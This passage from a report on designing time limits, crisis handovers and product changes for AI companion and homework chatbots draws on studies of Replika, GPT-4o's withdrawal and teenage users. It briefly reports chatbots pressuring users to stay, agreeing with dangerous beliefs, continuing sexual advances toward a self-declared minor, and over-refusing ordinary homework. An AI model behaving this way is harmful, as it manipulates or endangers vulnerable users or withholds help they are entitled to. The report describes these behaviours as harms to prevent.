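Tightening the limit from four hours to two reaches 90 more dependent users and interrupts 410 other users, or about five for each dependent user reached. Tightening it from two hours to one reaches only 50 more and interrupts another 1,350, or 27 for each. The limit may also not help the people it reaches, so the operator could start at four hours and tighten it only if a trial shows a benefit.

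### When time runs out during a crisis

A time limit is safer if the system hands a user in crisis over to a person before closing the chat. A simple timer would close it even if the user had just written that she didn't want to be alive tomorrow.

Ten minutes before the limit, the product warns her and checks her recent messages for signs of danger, and it keeps checking until the chat closes. An "I need help now" button stays on the screen throughout in case the software misses those signs. The product suspends the limit if it detects danger or she presses the button.

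The chatbot then tells her that the time limit no longer applies and asks directly whether she is safe. It offers several ways to reach a person: she can call or text a crisis line, contact the emergency services, or write to someone she trusts, and the chatbot can help with the first message. The chat stays open until she says somebody has answered. If nobody does, the chatbot suggests the next option. A child needs a way to get help that doesn't go through a parent, since the parent may be the source of the danger.

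When the controls take effect, the chatbot should keep its name and manner of speaking but drop any romance or story. A sudden change can feel like rejection. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how ChatGPT began to route emotionally distressed conversations to different models, and some users complained that this disrupted established conversations.

Afterwards, a short warning note goes into a safety record that memory resets don't erase, and the extra time doesn't count towards the next day's limit.

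The check for users in danger can use a low threshold, because a false alarm leads only to some extra chatting and an unnecessary question. Some users will pretend to be in danger to get more time. The operator should accept that, since challenging them would also mean challenging people who are telling the truth.

This handover is based on judgement rather than a trial. An operator should rehearse it with the crisis service before launch and then count how many users who start a handover reach a person.

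### Replika's change in 2023

The best-documented case of sudden removal is the companion app Replika. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered its developer to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika then removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere, without warning. Companions that had returned users' advances now replied "let's change the subject". Seven weeks later, the company let people who had joined before February restore the old behaviour.

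In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) compared 12,793 posts made in Replika's Reddit communities before and after the update.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

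The share of negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the season or updates in general probably don't explain the increase. But people with a grievance post more, and a baseline of four posts is very small. The word search for mental health problems was also crude. When the researchers read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious problems such as depression, only 34 explicitly mentioned a mental health struggle, and 32 of those blamed the changes to Replika.

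To test cause and effect, the researchers asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. Those who imagined their companion turning cold scored 51 out of 100 for mourning, compared with 8 for those whose companion stayed the same. When the company let users switch back, mourning after the cold update was 39. Offering the option to switch back when nothing had changed raised mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change. Letting users switch back after a cold update therefore removes only part of the distress, and these users were reacting to an imagined loss.

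Replika's case may also be unusual. According to *Me and My Bot* (2026), sexual roleplay is the main topic of less than 8% of posts about relationships in AI companion communities on Reddit. People may avoid the subject in public, but Replika users' reaction to losing sexual roleplay still may not predict how users would react to a time limit.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT in August 2025 and removed most users' access to GPT-4o, which many of them found warmer. After protests, it restored GPT-4o within days as an option for paying users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that the company then announced that developers would lose access to GPT-4o in February 2026.

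*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 #keep4o posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest slogan, so these percentages don't describe ChatGPT users in general.

Lai also found that 52% of the 31 posts describing the lost choice of model with words such as "forced" or "imposed" made claims about rights or consent, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about lost choice. Language about grief and friendship showed no such pattern. The way a company makes a change may therefore provoke protest in addition to any sadness about what was lost, though 31 posts are weak evidence.

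*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers a much larger set of about 57,000 classifiable posts from the same movement. About 15% of these posts were about users' experiences with GPT-4o, and 10% were about user rights and AI governance. Users also discussed the notice period and whether the replacement was ready. A company can control both of these even when it can't keep the old model.

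### What made some changes worse

Do and colleagues used 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments to compare 19 disruptions to AI companions, including shutdowns, new models and usage limits. They used software to classify the language in the 90 days before each disruption and the 14 days after. On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10% after a disruption, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 12%, although the margin of error for the second figure includes zero.

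Changes that removed part of what sustained the relationship, such as a particular character or romantic conversation, raised the odds of suicidal expression by a further 46% compared with other changes. The odds of lonely language rose by a further 49% when the company offered no practical help, such as a copy of old chats, temporary access to the old version, a farewell conversation or mental health resources. Of the 30 disruptions in the researchers' full list, 22 came without any of these.

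Companies that help their users may also differ in other ways, and the list over-represents changes that caused visible complaints. Posts also can't show how many people were in clinical danger. Still, a download button costs little, so an operator doesn't need strong proof to add one.

### Notice and a gradual change

Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss when they were warned that an immersive AI interaction was about to end than when it ended suddenly. The difference was larger for people who were more attached. The experiment did not test gradually reducing use, so the case for tapering relies more on judgement.

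If a new rule requires a two-hour daily limit, an operator could reduce the allowance of a user who talks for five hours a day by half an hour each week, reaching the limit after six weeks. Character.AI also lowered its limit in stages, but gave teenagers less than four weeks before it ended open chat. An operator facing a legal deadline should start the reductions early enough to finish by then.

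A company also has to make clear whether a change is final. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied posts about the end of companion relationships in five Reddit communities and found that people who thought a change was reversible could get stuck repeatedly trying to fix their companion. This seems to conflict with the Replika experiment, but a button that restores the old companion is different from a vague hope that it will return. The company should give users the button if they can go back, and otherwise tell them that the change is final and give a date.

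The same researchers found that people who ended the relationship themselves felt more closure. Those people may have been readier to leave, but the finding is still a reason to let users choose which day within the notice period to have their last conversation.

Saved chats only partly help users who lose an AI companion. In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied discussions on the Chinese platform RedNote after China issued rules for human-like chatbots, which took effect in July 2026. Several companies restricted or retired user-created characters. Some users moved their chat records to another service and felt that their companion had returned, while others felt they were talking to a stranger with the right memories. Records can also let someone carry a delusion into a new chat, so the operator should let users read or download them but should not automatically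 load them into another chatbot.

### Targeted limits for teenagers

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* examined teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots using 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts. A language model judged from the text whether a teenager had probably written each post. In a test on 1,000 posts, it missed about a quarter of those it should have attributed to teenagers.

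Some users wanted sensible limits for younger people and a block on sexual material. They objected to losing everything at once, because they also used the chatbots for comfort, creative writing and getting through hard moments. One had relied on an app to manage their mental health and lost access because they were under age. Users also asked for alternatives and time to adjust.

Other posts show why teenagers need protection. One user said they were underage, and the character continued its sexual advances. Others gave up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people, and one had a panic attack on waking to find the site down. The panic attack also suggests that sudden limits are risky, since a lockout without notice would look much like an outage.

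We can't tell from these posts what share of teenagers hold such views, and people who lose something they like have a reason to call it useful. But the posts are grounds for checking whether any proposed limit could block the dangerous use and leave the helpful one. A ban on sexual roleplay does this better than a ban on fiction.

### Users who move elsewhere

A strict limit can increase harm even when total chatbot time falls, if people move to a product with weaker safeguards. In the earlier example, 35 of the 60 minutes saved in one app went to other chatbots. If harm is proportional to time, that limit reduces total harm only if a minute in the other chatbots does less than about 1.7 times as much harm as a minute in the original app (60 divided by 35). Nobody can measure that ratio precisely.

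Users have more reason to leave when a limit removes everything they came for. An operator can keep more of them by leaving harmless uses in place and giving notice of the change. But it shouldn't weaken protection against acute danger to keep customers, because the same argument would justify removing any safeguard. When many products carry the same risk, a common legal minimum gives users less reason to switch.

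### Adults' autonomy

Adults are generally free to spend their time in ways others think unwise, and many have good reasons to use a companion chatbot. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) lists relief from loneliness for housebound people, help with medication and appointments for older adults, and conversation practice for people with social anxiety or autism. It also warns that relying on a companion may make it harder to return to human relationships.

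Having a choice may be valuable in itself. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) draws on self-determination theory, the psychological theory that well-being depends on connection, competence and autonomy. A compulsory limit on an AI companion could reduce both connection and autonomy for someone who has little of either.

The case for limiting even adults' use is strongest where the product interferes with their choices, as when a companion chatbot pressures a user to stay after they decide to go to bed. The company also earns money from users' attachment, so it is not a neutral judge of what they freely want. A person in a manic or psychotic episode may be unable to judge the risk.

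A rule should be compulsory when it stops the product from overriding a user's decision, as a ban on pleading with users to stay when they say goodbye does, or when it protects children from a serious danger. A default is better when most people are likely to benefit and the rest can easily opt out. Adults should choose for themselves where they reasonably want different things, as with romance or memory.

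Some of the RedNote users had similar preferences. They proposed stronger protection for minors, time reminders, longer notice, and letting adults choose the companion's role. Some would have accepted identity checks to keep an established relationship.

Users can also set limits for themselves. A limit set in the morning achieves little if the user can remove it with one tap at 1 a.m. Delaying any increase until the next day keeps the limit in place that night while leaving the user free to change it.

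Locking out individual adults whom software judges to be unwell is much harder to defend. The software will misjudge some of them, and a lockout could reinforce a user's belief that the developer is persecuting them. It is usually safer to change the AI's replies and offer human help without restricting access.

### A homework assistant for 14-year-olds

The main harms here are pupils losing the chance to learn and drifting from schoolwork into a dependent relationship with the assistant. The pupils need to explain their working, so the assistant keeps a text box.

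| Setting | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Each session starts from an assignment | Gives the chat a purpose and an end | Judgement |
| Hints and checked solutions, no finished answers | Pupils who practised with a plain chatbot did worse in the exam | Evidence, from a trial with an old model |
| Friendly persona with no romance, backstory or claimed feelings | Avoids inviting a relationship | Evidence that instructions improve replies to simulated teenagers; judgement that real ones will be less dependent |
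| No memory, except a list of skills practised and a parent's form for needs such as dyslexia | Supports teaching without building a personal profile | Evidence that stored notes can distort answers; judgement on the exceptions |
| New chat for each assignment, with no fixed turn cap | Drops old mistakes without stopping a pupil mid-problem | Judgement |
| Legal time limits where they apply, otherwise none at first | Homework can take a long evening | Law and judgement |
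| Danger check, help button and handover | Schoolwork must stop if a pupil is unsafe | Evidence that chatbots miss indirect hints; judgement on the handover |

The persona rule and the danger check should be compulsory. A parent could change the time limit, and a teacher could allow full solutions after a pupil has tried a problem.

If the product is new, all the settings can apply from the first day because nobody is attached to it yet, though the operator could still begin with a few schools. If the product is replacing an open chatbot, the operator should announce the change a month ahead, let pupils save their old chats, and tell them where else they can talk about personal problems.

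Before launch, the operator might decide that it will pause the rollout if the assistant refuses more than 2% of ordinary homework questions in a weekly sample, or if it continues with algebra even once after a user plainly says that someone is in danger. If personal conversations increased, the operator would change the instructions before considering a stricter time limit. These thresholds are judgements, and a small pilot would show whether they are realistic.

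### A companion app for adults

For this product, the main harms are dependence among the heaviest users and the chatbot agreeing with users' dangerous beliefs. The operator can't simply remove companionship, because people use the product for it.

| Setting | Status | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye, with no guilt, pleas or teasing hints | Compulsory | Respects a decision to leave | Evidence, from experiments on people |
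| No serious claim to be conscious | Compulsory | Prevents a false belief | Evidence that warm personas encourage it; judgement on the rule |
| Friendly character, with romance available | Choice | Adults want different relationships | Judgement |
| Four hours a day, with increases from the next day | Default | Reaches the heaviest users and interrupts few others | Judgement |
| Offer of a new chat with a neutral summary after 200 messages | Default | Stops the model from building on its earlier replies | Evidence from tests on models; judgement on the number |
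| Memory that records both sides and that users can edit | Choice at sign-up | Keeps the chatbot's corrections as well as the user's views | Evidence from tests on models |
| Danger check, help button and handover | Compulsory | The default limit could arrive in a crisis | Judgement on the design |
| Two months' notice of major changes, with saved chats and the old version where safe | Compulsory for the company | Reduces the shock of a loss | Some evidence for notice, practical help and an undo option; judgement on the length |

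Making a very warm character slightly less warm shouldn't count as a safety measure, because attachment peaked at moderate warmth in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

New accounts can start with these defaults, but existing users need a slower change, because nobody who has talked to a companion for years should be locked out by a setting they never saw. In the first month, the app could show them how long they spend in it. In the second, it could invite them to set a limit, and after that it could offer them the four-hour default once.

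The operator should introduce each compulsory change to a random tenth of accounts first and compare them with the rest. It should stop the rollout until staff find the cause if the limit cuts off even one conversation during a crisis, or if evidence from volunteers' phones shows that more than half of the saved time has gone to other chatbots. If users are still trying to rebuild an old companion after a month, the operator should consider restoring it.

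Greater use of the help button is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the limit is distressing people or that people who were already distressed have found the button. Before the company decides whether to reverse the change, trained staff should contact users who agree to it and ask why they used the button.
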